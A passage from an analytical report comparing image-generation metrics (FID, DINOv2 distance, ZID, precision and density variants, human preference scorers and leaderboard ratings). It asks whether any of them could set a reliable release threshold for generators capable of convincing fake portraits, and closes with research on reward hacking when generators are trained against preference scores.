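DINOv2 is a large improvement over FID on ImageNet and bedrooms, but not on portraits. On ImageNet, FID's correlation has the wrong sign, partly because of the DiT-XL-2 run with strong guidance. On portraits, FID's correlation of −0.60 depends heavily on one model that did badly on both measures. Without that model, the correlation is −0.24 for FID and −0.33 for DINOv2. With so few models, none of the portrait correlations is reliably different from zero.

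Individual portrait generators show how this could affect a release decision. InsGen and Projected-GAN both had an FID of 3.46, but viewers misjudged 26% of images in the test of InsGen and only 12% in the test of Projected-GAN. The DINOv2 distance ranks this pair correctly but misranks InsGen and StyleGAN-XL. StyleGAN-XL appears much better, with a distance of 240 to InsGen's 436, but viewers accepted only 16% of its fake faces as real, compared with 24% of InsGen's. A developer who restricted any model with a distance below 300 would restrict StyleGAN-XL and release InsGen, even though InsGen made the more convincing faces.

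The new features don't supply an absolute scale either. In each of the four datasets, one model had a human error rate of about 21%, but these models' DINOv2 distances were 882 on CIFAR-10, 228 on ImageNet, 440 on bedrooms and 515 on portraits. A threshold of 300 would therefore mean something different for each dataset. Even real photographs don't score 0. The CIFAR-10 test images were 31 away from the training images, mostly because the sample was limited.

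### CMMD, MIND and ZID

CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces FID's formula with maximum mean discrepancy and uses CLIP features. It compares the similarity of images within each set, real and generated, with the similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, these similarities balance. CMMD doesn't assume bell-shaped features, and because it uses a Gaussian measure of similarity, matching the mean and covariance is not enough to bring the distance to zero. The older Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is a related metric with a simpler measure of similarity, so it can miss differences between sets that match in mean, covariance, and third-order statistics such as skewness.

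MIND (Monge Inception Distance) appeared in 2026 and addresses the same weakness differently. It projects the features onto many lines and, on each line, compares the sorted real values with the sorted generated ones. In the earlier example, the two spikes at −1 and +1 would not line up with a bell curve, so the distance would be greater than zero. Berthet and colleagues designed MIND to need fewer samples than FID, but that doesn't guarantee that the result will match what people see. Stein and colleagues tried a less computationally demanding approximation to this family of distances and found that it was stable with as few as 10,000 images but tracked human judgement poorly.

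Chen proposes a third replacement, ZID, which combines six statistics. It gives a score, a test of whether the real and generated images differ as sets, and, where possible, the direction of the difference. The test mixes the two sets, relabels the images "real" or "generated" at random, and recalculates the score, repeating this 499 times in the main experiments. If the true labels give a higher score than nearly all the random ones, the two sets probably come from different distributions. The optimised noise that fooled FID scored 17.2 on ZID, compared with 0.86 for fresh real photographs.

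ZID also detected a wider range of problems than the 12 outside methods it was compared with. Chen altered real features in eight ways, such as shifting them, narrowing their spread or splitting them into clusters, and counted how often each metric detected the change with 200 samples per set. ZID detected every type at least 70% of the time, while each outside method missed at least one type almost entirely. When Chen made each alteration gradually worse, FID did not track the severity for five of the eight types, and it tended to move in the wrong direction as variety shrank.

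However, greater sensitivity to every kind of difference can be a drawback for a release threshold. Chen ran the face generator StyleGAN2-ADA with truncation, a setting that makes its faces less varied and more typical. The ZID score, measured against the generator's normal output, was 0.52 for another normal batch, 627 with mild truncation and about 1.4 million with strong truncation. The increase correctly reflects the lost variety, but a less varied set of faces isn't necessarily less convincing.

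The test of difference is no better as a threshold, because with enough samples, almost any generator's images will differ detectably from the reference photographs. All four BigGAN settings and all three runs of a CIFAR-10 diffusion model failed it, some with only 200 generated images. Failing the test shows that a difference exists, but not whether a person would notice it.

Chen also says that comparing scores requires the same sample size, features, reference images and preprocessing. The random relabelling gives ZID a fixed meaning for "no detectable difference", which FID lacks. This is a real advance, but it doesn't give ZID a fixed meaning for "dangerous". CMMD and MIND have the same gap. A developer can use either to rank models, but would need outside evidence to say what distance corresponds to, for example, 30 accepted fakes in 100. Chen's experiments don't provide that evidence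 for ZID either, because they compare it with known alterations and generator settings.

### The choice of reference photographs

Even with a different formula and different features, the score still depends on the reference set, which researchers often inherit from earlier papers without much thought. Lee and Pak (2026) show in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* that this choice can reverse the result. They used an early Stable Diffusion model and varied only the number of denoising steps, from 15 to 50. More steps generally gave better images according to ImageReward, a preference score. They compared the images with six reference sets, using prompts matched to each set.

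As the generated images got better, FID improved when the reference was either of two sets of face photographs, but worsened when it was ImageNet or either of two collections of everyday scenes, COCO and Flickr30K. Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how tightly the reference images cluster in feature space, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between datasets in how FID responded to extra steps. Changes in FID followed changes in precision, a measure of realism, almost exactly on the face sets, but followed recall, a measure of variety, more closely on the more varied sets.

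The effect remained after switching to KID or to DINOv2 features, the fix that worked best in 2023. With DINOv2, tightness accounted for even more of the variation, about 83%. The exact figures call for caution because six datasets are very few for this kind of analysis and ImageReward is itself a model's estimate of quality. But a metric that moves in opposite directions on different reference sets needs a fixed reference set before any threshold makes sense.

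Lee and Pak recommend tightly clustered sets such as FFHQ, which consists of portraits. However, in the 2023 study by Stein and colleagues, FID and the DINOv2 distance failed to track human judgement of portraits. The two findings are compatible because Lee and Pak followed one model as its settings improved, while Stein and colleagues compared models with different designs and training methods. FID may be good at showing that a particular model has improved but poor at showing which of two unrelated models makes more convincing faces. That would limit its use in a release threshold for fake portraits, which has to work across unrelated models.

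FID computed against a general set of portraits also can't measure likeness. If a user asks for a senator and the generator makes an excellent photograph of a stranger, the image's features may still fit FFHQ well. To measure likeness with FID, a tester would need thousands of photographs of the senator, and an ordinary person might have only a few dozen online.

### FID as a development check

FID has lasted because researchers constantly need to check quickly whether a change made their model better or worse. Computing it requires no human judges, and the formula is simple to implement. Even the slower DINOv2 version took only about 15 minutes to extract features from 50,000 images on a single older graphics card. Researchers who use the same images, code and settings can reproduce each other's results.

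Many of the faults above also matter less inside one project. If every version of a model is scored with the same number of samples and the same resizing filter, the errors from these choices are likely to be similar each time and mostly cancel in the comparison. Stein and colleagues suggest this as one reason FID works better in practice than its theory implies. Another is that real image features may be close enough to bell-shaped for the mean and covariance to capture most of what matters. They found that the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance, which doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution, ranked models almost identically when both used the same features.

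In a typical example, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* whether averaging the predictions of several diffusion models at every step would produce better images, since averaging often improves classifiers. On CIFAR-10, averaging five models slightly improved the quantity that the models learn to minimise. But the FID was 4.98, compared with an average of 4.79 for the individual models, so the extra computation did not improve FID. They used 10,000 images instead of the usual 50,000, which they noted makes FID too high. That was acceptable because they were comparing two scores measured in the same way.

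A large jump in FID is a useful warning. If a model's FID rises from 5 to 40 overnight, something has probably broken, and the developer can look at the images to find out what. A false alarm does little harm.

Low cost is a weaker argument for using FID in a release decision than in routine research. A research team may want to check a model many times a week, and recruiting viewers each time would be impractical, but a release happens only once per model. Stein and colleagues used roughly 25 people per model and paid each about £1.90 for a 15-minute session, so participant payments came to less than £50 per model.

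## Do precision and recall give a usable measure of realism?

A developer worried about convincing fakes needs to know how realistic a model's images are. FID doesn't measure this on its own, because it combines realism with variety, and a model can score badly for lacking either. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compares two GANs that generated handwritten digits and both had an FID of 49. One produced clean digits but left out some of the ten, while the other produced all ten badly.

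They proposed two numbers instead. Precision is the share of the generator's output that could have come from the real data, and recall is the share of the real data that the generator could have produced. Formally, they split each distribution into a shared part and a remainder:

real = β × shared + (1 − β) × missed

generated = α × shared + (1 − α) × invented

Here α is precision and β is recall. If the real images are half cats and half dogs and the generator makes only cats, then α = 1 and β = 0.5. If it makes cats and dogs equally often but half of its output is six-legged monsters, then α = 0.5 and β = 1. When a generator makes the right animals in the wrong proportions, the mismatch can be divided between precision and recall in more than one way, so Sajjadi and colleagues reported a curve of (α, β) pairs. Most researchers now use a simpler version that gives one value for precision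 and one for recall.

### The nearest-neighbour version

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, replaced the curve with a question about distances: does a generated image lie about as close to a real image as real images lie to each other? The calculation has four steps:

1. Take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images and turn each into a list of features. They used VGG-16, an older network trained on the ImageNet categories.
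2. For each real image, find the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour, with k = 3. Draw a ball with that radius around the image.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls.
4. Draw balls around the generated images in the same way. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one of them.

They compared several setups of the face generator StyleGAN, two of which had almost equally good FID scores but very different precision. The one with higher precision made high-quality portraits with limited variety, while nearly all of the other's images were poor. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) still presents this version of precision and recall as the way to separate fidelity from coverage.

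### One outlier can make a bad image count as realistic

The radius of each ball depends on how isolated its real image is. Suppose each image has only one feature, the real images lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and k = 2.

| Real image | Distance to second-nearest real image | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 to 18 |

A generated image at 6 lies in a gap, three units from the nearest real image. It still counts as fully realistic because the ball around the outlier at 10 contains it.

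Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, tried to fix this by counting balls. With N real images x, M generated images y, and B(x) for the ball around a real image, their two metrics are

density = (1 / kM) × Σ (number of real balls that contain y), summed over the generated images

coverage = (1 / N) × (number of real balls that contain at least one generated image)

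Density replaces precision, and coverage replaces recall. The image at 6 is in one ball, so its density is 1/2 = 0.5. An image at 1.5 is in four balls, so its density is 4/2 = 2. A generator that made only these two images would have an average density of 1.25. The nominal best value is 1, the expected density when the real and generated distributions are identical, so this generator would score above it even though half of its output is in the gap.

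The same thing happens with real photographs. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) reports scores for 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. RESFLOW, an older model, had the highest density, 2.47. Four odd photographs contributed heavily to this score, including a grey ship seen from above and a horse that seemed to have two legs. Each had more than 10,000 of RESFLOW's 50,000 images inside its ball. When Salvy and colleagues shrank the oversized balls, RESFLOW's score fell to 0.00.

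### Fifteen experiments with known answers

Räisä and colleagues asked whether each new metric had fixed the faults of the older ones without adding its own. They tested six pairs of metrics in 15 experiments, most of them from earlier papers. The data were artificial, usually 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points, so the right answer was known. In one experiment, the generated points start far from the real ones, move through them and come out on the other side. A good metric should rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0.

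Most experiments had two main pass criteria. The "purpose" criterion required the score to behave in the right general way, and the "bounds" criterion required it to be within 0.05 of 0 or 1 when that was the correct value. The table counts the passes for the six fidelity metrics, and its totals include three further criteria on sample size and scaling.

| Metric | When a generated image counts as realistic | Purpose (of 14) | Bounds (of 13) | Total (of 30) |
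|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | It is inside at least one real ball | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| Density | It is inside many real balls | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| Integrated α-precision | It is inside a single large ball holding a given share of the real data, averaged over all shares | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Precision cover | Its own ball contains several real images | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Symmetric precision | Takes the lower of precision and a reversed version of it | 5 | 4 | 10 |
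| Probabilistic precision | It has a high estimated probability of belonging to the real data | 9 | 2 | 13 |

All six passed the purpose mark when the two sets simply moved apart. None gave the right value for two overlapping cubes or reached a stable value as both samples grew. Results on most other experiments were mixed. Precision, for example, could track the loss or invention of whole groups of images, but a single outlier distorted it. Symmetric precision handled points on the surface of a sphere, where most of the others failed, but it failed several simpler experiments.

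### The same score means different things in different settings

Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these metrics is suitable for absolute judgements, mainly because of the bounds results. An integrated α-precision of about 0.5 was the best any generator could get in 64 dimensions, but the same score indicated bad data in fewer dimensions.

Density had the opposite problem and reached about 200 in some high-dimensional experiments. In 64 dimensions, a typical point from a standard bell-shaped distribution is about 8 units from the centre and 11 from another such point. Its fifth-nearest neighbour among 1,000 is about 9 units away, so a ball around the point that reaches this neighbour also includes the centre, where there is almost no real data. If a generator made only points near the centre, they would fall inside nearly every ball. With k = 5, a point inside all 1,000 balls has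 a density of 1,000/5 = 200. The closest equivalent in images might be a generator that makes only bland, average faces.

Even a perfect generator can get a low precision score. When Naeem and colleagues drew the real and generated sets from the same 64-dimensional distribution, precision was only 0.68, so about a third of the generated samples counted as unrealistic. A rule that restricted models with a precision above 0.7 would not have restricted this generator.

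The score also depends on the feature extractor. Naeem and colleagues measured the density of one GAN's handwritten digits as 0.047 with 4,096 features from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and as 0.491 with 64 features from an untrained VGG-16. They thought the second score was fairer, because the digits looked good and ImageNet contains little like them. As with FID, a threshold would need a strict protocol, and this one would also have to fix k.

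### A large difference in one dimension can disappear

In another experiment, the real and generated points differed by 6 standard deviations in one dimension and were identical in up to 1,000 others. A cut-off halfway between the two sets in that one dimension would sort more than 99.8% of the points correctly, but all six fidelity metrics failed the purpose mark.

Most of them failed because they use straight-line distance, which adds up the squared differences in every dimension. When the real and generated data differ in one dimension and match in one other, the typical distance is about 2 between two real points and 6.3 between a real and a generated point. When they match in 1,000 others, the distances are 44.7 and 45.1, a difference of less than 1%. A ball around a real point that is big enough to reach its real neighbours will then usually reach generated points too.

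This suggests, but doesn't prove, that precision could miss a change confined to facial likeness. Suppose two versions of a model produce the same portrait, with the same light, clothes and skin texture, but one shows a recognisable senator and the other a stranger. If likeness affects only a few of the 4,096 VGG-16 features, the two versions could have nearly the same precision. This is an inference from artificial data, since Räisä and colleagues didn't test faces. A person's identity might affect many features, which would make the problem milder. It might also barely affect them, because VGG-16 learned to recognise object categories and not people, and in that case a better formula wouldn't help.

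Integrated α-precision came closest to passing. It was near 0, the correct value, with the fewest and the most extra dimensions, but it wasn't steady in between. Räisä and colleagues suspect that it did better because the small neural network it first trains on the real data learned features that made the difference stand out. If they are right, a metric for likeness would need features that emphasise identity.

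As with ZID, though, a more sensitive measure isn't always better. Sajjadi and colleagues warned against scoring generators by how easily a trained classifier can tell their images from real ones, because the classifier might rely on a barely visible artefact and give the better model a lower score. Straight-line distance doesn't distinguish a change in likeness from such an artefact if both change the features by the same amount.

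### Are the experiments fair?

One objection is that clouds of artificial points are nothing like photographs. Räisä and colleagues reply that simple data let them isolate one fault at a time and know the correct score, and that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. The first reason is convincing, but the second is weaker because some of the faults may rarely matter for images. For example, all six metrics failed to distinguish whole numbers from continuous ones, which is a problem for spreadsheets of people's ages but probably not for image features. Even without the two experiments designed for tables of data, though, density would pass only 16 of the remaining 26 criteria and precision only 10.

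Another objection is that an imperfect metric can still be useful. Räisä and colleagues agree and don't expect a metric to pass every test. They ask users to know a metric's faults and show that those faults don't matter in their setting. This is reasonable, and a researcher comparing two versions of the same model can often do it. It is much harder to do for a release threshold on fake portraits. The threshold needs a score with a fixed meaning, and the metric may need to detect a narrow change in a face. Both are among the things the metrics did worst.

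### The newer metrics

Salvy and colleagues designed Clipped Density partly in answer to Räisä and colleagues, and presented it at a 2026 conference. It changes density in three ways. It shrinks any ball larger than the median to the median radius, caps each generated image's contribution at 1, and divides the result by the score that real images get against each other. In the earlier example, the median radius is 2, so the outlier's ball shrinks to cover only 8 to 12. Before the final division, the image at 6 then scores 0 and the image at 1.5 scores 1.

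The resulting scale is easier to interpret. A score of 0.8 means the same fidelity as a set of 80% real images and 20% bad ones. When Salvy and colleagues mixed real ImageNet photographs with images of random noise, the score fell in proportion to the share of noise. But noise is easy to tell from a photograph, so this test doesn't show what a score of 0.8 means for a generator whose worst images have slightly wrong hands.

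Salvy and colleagues also reran the benchmark. In their run, Clipped Density passed 19 of the 30 criteria and ordinary density passed 17. (Density had originally passed 18, but the random numbers differ between runs.) Clipped Density failed both criteria in the experiment with one differing dimension.

The comparison with people is more encouraging, except for faces. Clipped Density had a correlation above 0.8 with the human error rates that Stein and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedroom photographs, but no significant correlation on the FFHQ portraits. The following table combines some of the two groups' results.

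| Generator | Images | Clipped Density | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected-GAN | Bedrooms | 0.12 | 14% |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 0.13 | 15% |
| iDDPM | Bedrooms | 0.44 | 30% |
| Latent diffusion model | ImageNet | 0.57 | 31% |
| DiT-XL-2 | ImageNet | 0.74 | 29% |
| DiT-XL-2, strong guidance | ImageNet | 1.00 | 33% |
| Projected-GAN | Portraits | 0.03 | 12% |
| InsGen | Portraits | 0.12 | 26% |

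For bedrooms and ImageNet, Clipped Density separates the weak generators from the strong ones, which FID often failed to do. However, as the score rises from 0.44 to more than double that, the error rate hardly changes. A score of 0.12 corresponds to an error rate of 14% for bedrooms but 26% for portraits. Clipped Density also misranks the two face generators that the DINOv2 distance misranks. StyleGAN-XL scored 0.26 on portraits, more than twice InsGen's score, although InsGen's faces were more convincing.

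*CADMA* (November 2026) measures diversity. Ordinary coverage lets one generated image cover many real ones. In the earlier example, if a generator made one image at 1.5 and four at 6, the ball around every real image would contain at least one generated image, and coverage would be 1, the maximum. *CADMA* caps the radius of each ball at the average, 2.8 here, and pairs each generated image with at most one real image. Only one pair is possible in this example, so the score is 0.2. In controlled tests on artificial data and CIFAR-10, *CADMA* had an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.209 for coverage.

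This is a clear improvement for researchers who want varied output, but variety matters less for a threshold on fake portraits. *CADMA* also warns that its scores depend on the feature extractor and shouldn't replace human inspection.

### Does high precision mean "looks real"?

High precision means that the generated images have features close to those of some real images in the reference set. People often don't judge such images realistic, and Stein and colleagues found that high precision did not consistently go with a high human error rate.

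Clipped Density is capped at 1, but without the cap DiT-XL-2 with strong guidance would have scored about 1.6, well above the real photographs it was meant to imitate. Salvy and colleagues attribute such scores to guidance, which makes a model produce more typical images and fewer unusual ones. Despite the high score, viewers correctly told the model's images from real photographs about two times in three, well above the half expected from guessing.

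Precision can also score a realistic image as unrealistic. If we remove the real image at 10 from the earlier example and score it as a new photograph, its precision is 0 because the remaining balls reach no further than 5. A convincing fake of a senator in a hospital bed could also score 0 if the reference photographs contained nothing like it.

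## Do human preference scores track photorealism?

Unlike FID and precision, a preference score needs no reference photographs. The model that produces it, the scorer, is trained on people's choices between images. People can like an image without believing that a camera took it, so a high score doesn't show that a fake is convincing, even though using human reactions looks like progress.

### How a scorer learns from choices

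A typical training example consists of two images made from the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. The scorer gives each image a number, r. As *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) explains, the standard method fits these numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

loss = −ln P(the chosen image beats the other)

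If image A scores 3 and image B scores 2, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. In the second case, training changes the scorer so that the score gap between such images shrinks or reverses. After training on hundreds of thousands of choices, the scorer can estimate which of two unfamiliar images most people would pick.

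The formula uses only the difference between two scores, which is a problem for a threshold. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. So would adding 5 only for prompts that ask for portraits, because training only compares images made from the same prompt. A score of 10 may therefore not mean the same thing for a portrait as for a landscape. A regulator could get repeatable numbers by fixing one version of the scorer and one list of prompts, but training doesn't tie those numbers to a level of realism.

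Four widely used scorers were trained on different sets of human choices. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares the datasets, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares the instructions given to raters.

| Scorer | Network it builds on | Choices in its dataset | What raters had to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
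| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP | 137,000 | Match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |
| PickScore (2023) | CLIP | 584,000 | Which image they personally preferred |
| HPSv2 (2023) | CLIP | 798,000 | Personal aesthetic appeal, match to the prompt and image quality |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | 1.17 million | Aesthetics, match to the prompt and overall coherence |

Under these instructions, raters were never asked whether an image looked like a photograph. ImageReward's instructions came closest because they mentioned fidelity, but raters had to weigh it against two other criteria.

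HPSv3 is the most carefully built of the four. Its dataset includes 57,759 real photographs, which Ma and colleagues added to teach the scorer what very good images look like. They kept only the photographs that an automatic aesthetic score ranked in the top 10% of their category. For most of the data, raters first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each pair, and training used only the pairs on which they agreed strongly.

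This care made HPSv3 better at predicting preference. It correctly predicted 76.9% of the choices in its own test set, compared with 65.6% for PickScore, 65.3% for HPSv2 and 58.6% for ImageReward. When Ma and colleagues ranked 11 generators by their HPSv3 scores, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.94. Developers therefore have good reason to use HPSv3 to predict which model customers will like.

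### What a leaderboard rating means

A leaderboard uses people's votes directly. On Arena, a popular voting site, a visitor enters a prompt, sees images from two models and picks one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula in different units:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25), or about 64%, of votes against the lower-rated model. The result depends only on the gap, so it is the same for ratings of 1,100 and 1,000 as for 1,500 and 1,400. In the ranking for photorealistic prompts that Arena (2026) published on 9 April, the top model had a rating of 1,266 and the tenth had 1,163, so voters should choose the top model's image over the tenth's about 64% of the time. A gap of that size could occur whether or not either model's images pass as photographs.

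Ratings can also drift across a fixed threshold. The highest-rated OpenAI model in Arena's photorealistic ranking scored 1254 in February and 1245 in April. Sampling error could explain the 9-point drop, and OpenAI's best model had presumably not got worse. But a rule restricting models rated above 1250 would have applied to OpenAI's best model in February and not in April.

### Strong guidance and vivid colours

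Stronger guidance can raise a preference score while the image gets worse. *Guidance Matters* (2026) demonstrates this with Stable Diffusion XL and the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse." (On the scale used there, 1 means no guidance.)

| Guidance scale | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 31.45 |
| 10 | 32.23 |
| 15 | 32.57 |
| 20 | 32.60 |

The score kept rising even though the strongest guidance degraded the image. Over a larger set of prompts, average scores from HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIP also rose across this range, but those from PickScore and an aesthetics predictor did not. The aesthetics predictor takes only the image as input, so a closer match to the prompt can't raise its score. PickScore is a less certain exception, because *Guidance Matters* elsewhere lists it among the scores that strong guidance affects.

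There are two plausible reasons for the rise. Stronger guidance usually makes an image match its prompt better, which the scorers are supposed to measure. People also tend to like bright colours, so many of the images that raters chose probably resembled the output of strong guidance. Since strong guidance usually worsens FID, a developer could increase guidance and get a better preference score but a worse FID from the same weights.

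The bias is large enough to distort research. *Guidance Matters* tested eight methods that are supposed to improve on ordinary guidance, including one designed to exploit the bias. That method scored higher than ordinary guidance on HPSv2 for 67% of 3,200 prompts, but for only 47% when ordinary guidance was raised to the same effective strength. Another method, APG, reduces oversaturation, which should make photographs look more natural. Its images scored higher on HPSv2 for only 18% of prompts, while their scores from the aesthetics predictor were about equal to those for ordinary guidance.

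Guidance changes many things at once, so Fang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Too Vivid to Be Real?*, isolated colour by increasing the saturation of real photographs. Scores from ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3 rose as the colours became unnaturally vivid.

They then paired real photographs with synthetic images of the same scene, many made with excessive guidance, and checked which image each scorer rated higher. Guessing would pick the real photograph 50% of the time. ImageReward rated it higher 42.7% of the time, PickScore 48.5% and HPSv3 58.3%. A metric that Fang and colleagues built for colour realism did so 80.1% of the time, but it had an advantage because it was trained to rank real photographs first and then order synthetic versions by how much guidance was used.

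The scorers did better in another test. Trained raters judged the colour realism of 6,690 generated images, and their ratings correlated with HPSv3 at 0.74, PickScore at 0.71 and ImageReward at 0.63. So the scorers tend to give lower scores to generated images with unrealistic colours. They did worse on pairs in which one image was a real photograph, the comparison that matters most for realism.

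### Why a bad photograph can be a good fake

A fake image doesn't have to be attractive to be convincing. Suppose a forger wants a picture of a senator in a hospital bed that looks as if a visitor took it with a phone. A convincing version might have harsh light, awkward framing and some blur. If it looked like a magazine portrait, viewers would doubt that a visitor took it. Darkness and blur also hide details that generators often get wrong, such as fingers, lettering and skin texture.

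This argument rests on how people expect snapshots to look, and measuring how much an unpolished style increases belief would take an experiment. But engineers who want realism treat too much polish as a fault. *RealGen* (2025) trains a generator against software that detects AI images, including one detector that checks for flaws such as smooth, greasy-looking skin and unnatural background blur. It measures realism by the detectors' scores and scores how well the image matches the prompt separately.

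Preference scores can be very low for unpolished photographs. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, collected 2,928 real photographs whose makers had apparently chosen effects such as blur, grain or extreme exposure. For each one, they generated a clean image of the same subject by leaving the effect out of the prompt, then scored both images against a prompt that explicitly asked for the effect. The preference model HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and 13.2 for the look of degraded film.

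The AI image got the higher score even though only the real photograph matched the prompt. The likely reason is that the real photographs in HPSv3's training data came from the top 10% by aesthetic score. Guo and colleagues don't regard this as a malfunction, because HPSv3 finds pleasing images, as its makers intended. The photographs Guo and colleagues used came from a photography site, so they differ from careless phone pictures, but the blur and poor exposure are similar.

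The group also compared generators. Two of them, Google's Nano Banana and DanceFlux, show what could happen under a release threshold. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX that its developers trained to score well on HPSv2.1. The group gave both generators 300 ordinary captions and 300 altered ones that asked for unattractive qualities, such as poor lighting or clashing colours.

| Generator | Average HPSv3 score, ordinary prompts | Average HPSv3 score, altered prompts |
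|---|---|---|
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 |

Nano Banana's score fell because it made the ugly images that the prompts asked for, while DanceFlux mostly kept making attractive ones. Under the rule "restrict above 10", a tester using ordinary prompts would restrict both models, but one using the altered prompts, which are closer to what our forger would type, would restrict DanceFlux and release Nano Banana. Some of the altered prompts asked for surreal effects that no forger would want, so the size of the drop doesn't measure skill at faking snapshots. But a low score could clearly come from greater control over the image.

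Emotion causes a similar problem. A fake of a politician losing his temper needs an angry face. Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, then scored both versions against a prompt that asked for anger. HPSv3 scored the angry face higher only 19% of the time. BLIP, which measures only how well an image matches its text, did so 96% of the time.

### Attractive faces

Portraits are the most relevant images for fakes of real people, and Mannering and colleagues found a strong bias in how people judge them. They asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces, some by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants were told that AI had made all of the images, but half were real photographs of celebrities. They also rated how attractive each face was.

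To keep realism out of the comparison, the researchers first looked only at how participants ranked the two real photographs in each set. Under both instructions, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, though the effect was weaker when the instruction mentioned fidelity.

The researchers then simulated a leaderboard from these rankings. They matched less attractive real faces, with an average attractiveness of 34 out of 100, against more attractive AI faces, with an average of 68. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the AI faces averaged a rating of 1562 and the real faces 1438, a 124-point lead that corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. When they instead matched more attractive real faces against less attractive AI ones, the real faces led by only 12 rating points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller, at 10 points rather than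 34.

The result shows that votes like these could put AI faces well above real photographs. Even with the fidelity instruction, the attractive AI faces led by 117 points. Because this was a simulation, it doesn't show that attractiveness has changed the order of models on Arena.

Preference scores have the same bias. The researchers used software to change 40 facial attributes one at a time, producing 16,000 images, and measured how strongly each scorer's output correlated with each change. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of any attribute for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30), and the correlation vanished when each image had a detailed caption. This may be because ImageReward's instructions to raters put the least weight on personal taste. The editing software might have produced cleaner images of attractive faces, so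 the researchers also tested HPSv3 on two sets of real photographs. The correlation was 0.35 in both.

One of their examples would be a problem for any threshold based on these scores. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, to generate an attractive face, and GPT-Image-2, a far stronger model from 2026, to generate an unattractive one with the same structure. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and another scorer called MPS all gave the older model's image the higher score, despite its visible flaws.

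The bias toward attractive faces might sometimes favor believable images too. Mannering and colleagues cite an experiment by Makowski and colleagues in which participants were asked which faces were AI-generated, though all were real, and tended to judge the more attractive ones as real. But participants saw the faces only briefly and didn't know the people. In a fake of a particular person, making the face more attractive can reduce the likeness. For example, giving a tired 70-year-old senator smooth skin may raise the image's score but make it look less like him.

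### What happens when developers train against the scores

Developers also use preference scores as training targets, scoring a generator's images and training it to make high-scoring ones more likely. *AutoRubric-T2I* gives an example in which training against HPSv3 produced a high-scoring image that looked good but broke specific requirements in the prompt. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines as a rise in the score while people judge the images to be worse.

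Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, studied this in models that fill in a missing part of a picture, a form of photo editing. For each picture, they generated 16 ways to fill the gap. They used a scorer to pick the best and worst, then trained the model to favour images like the best one. They repeated this with nine scorers and used GPT-4 as a separate judge.

Training with HPSv2 produced images with bright light, rich detail and vivid colours, while training with PickScore produced dim light, simple scenes and muted colours. Whether these shifts helped depended on the starting model. HPSv2 improved FLUX.1 Fill's plainer images but made BrushNet's already vibrant ones unnaturally bright.

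| Scorer used in training | GPT-4 rating of BrushNet | GPT-4 rating of FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| All nine combined | 82.2 | 84.6 |

With more training data, the models trained on HPSv2 kept improving on the preference scores, but GPT-4's ratings eventually fell. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, so this is weaker evidence than a drop in human ratings. The direction of PickScore's bias is also unclear. Fang and colleagues found that its score rises when real photographs become more saturated, and Ma and colleagues got oversaturated images when they used it to choose among candidates over several rounds. The direction seems to depend on the images being compared.

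Combining scorers worked well for Shen and colleagues, presumably because opposite biases partly cancel. But *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a combination only partly prevented reward hacking. Several different scorers led to images with visible artefacts, and realism improved when the researchers added a small model trained to detect such artefacts.

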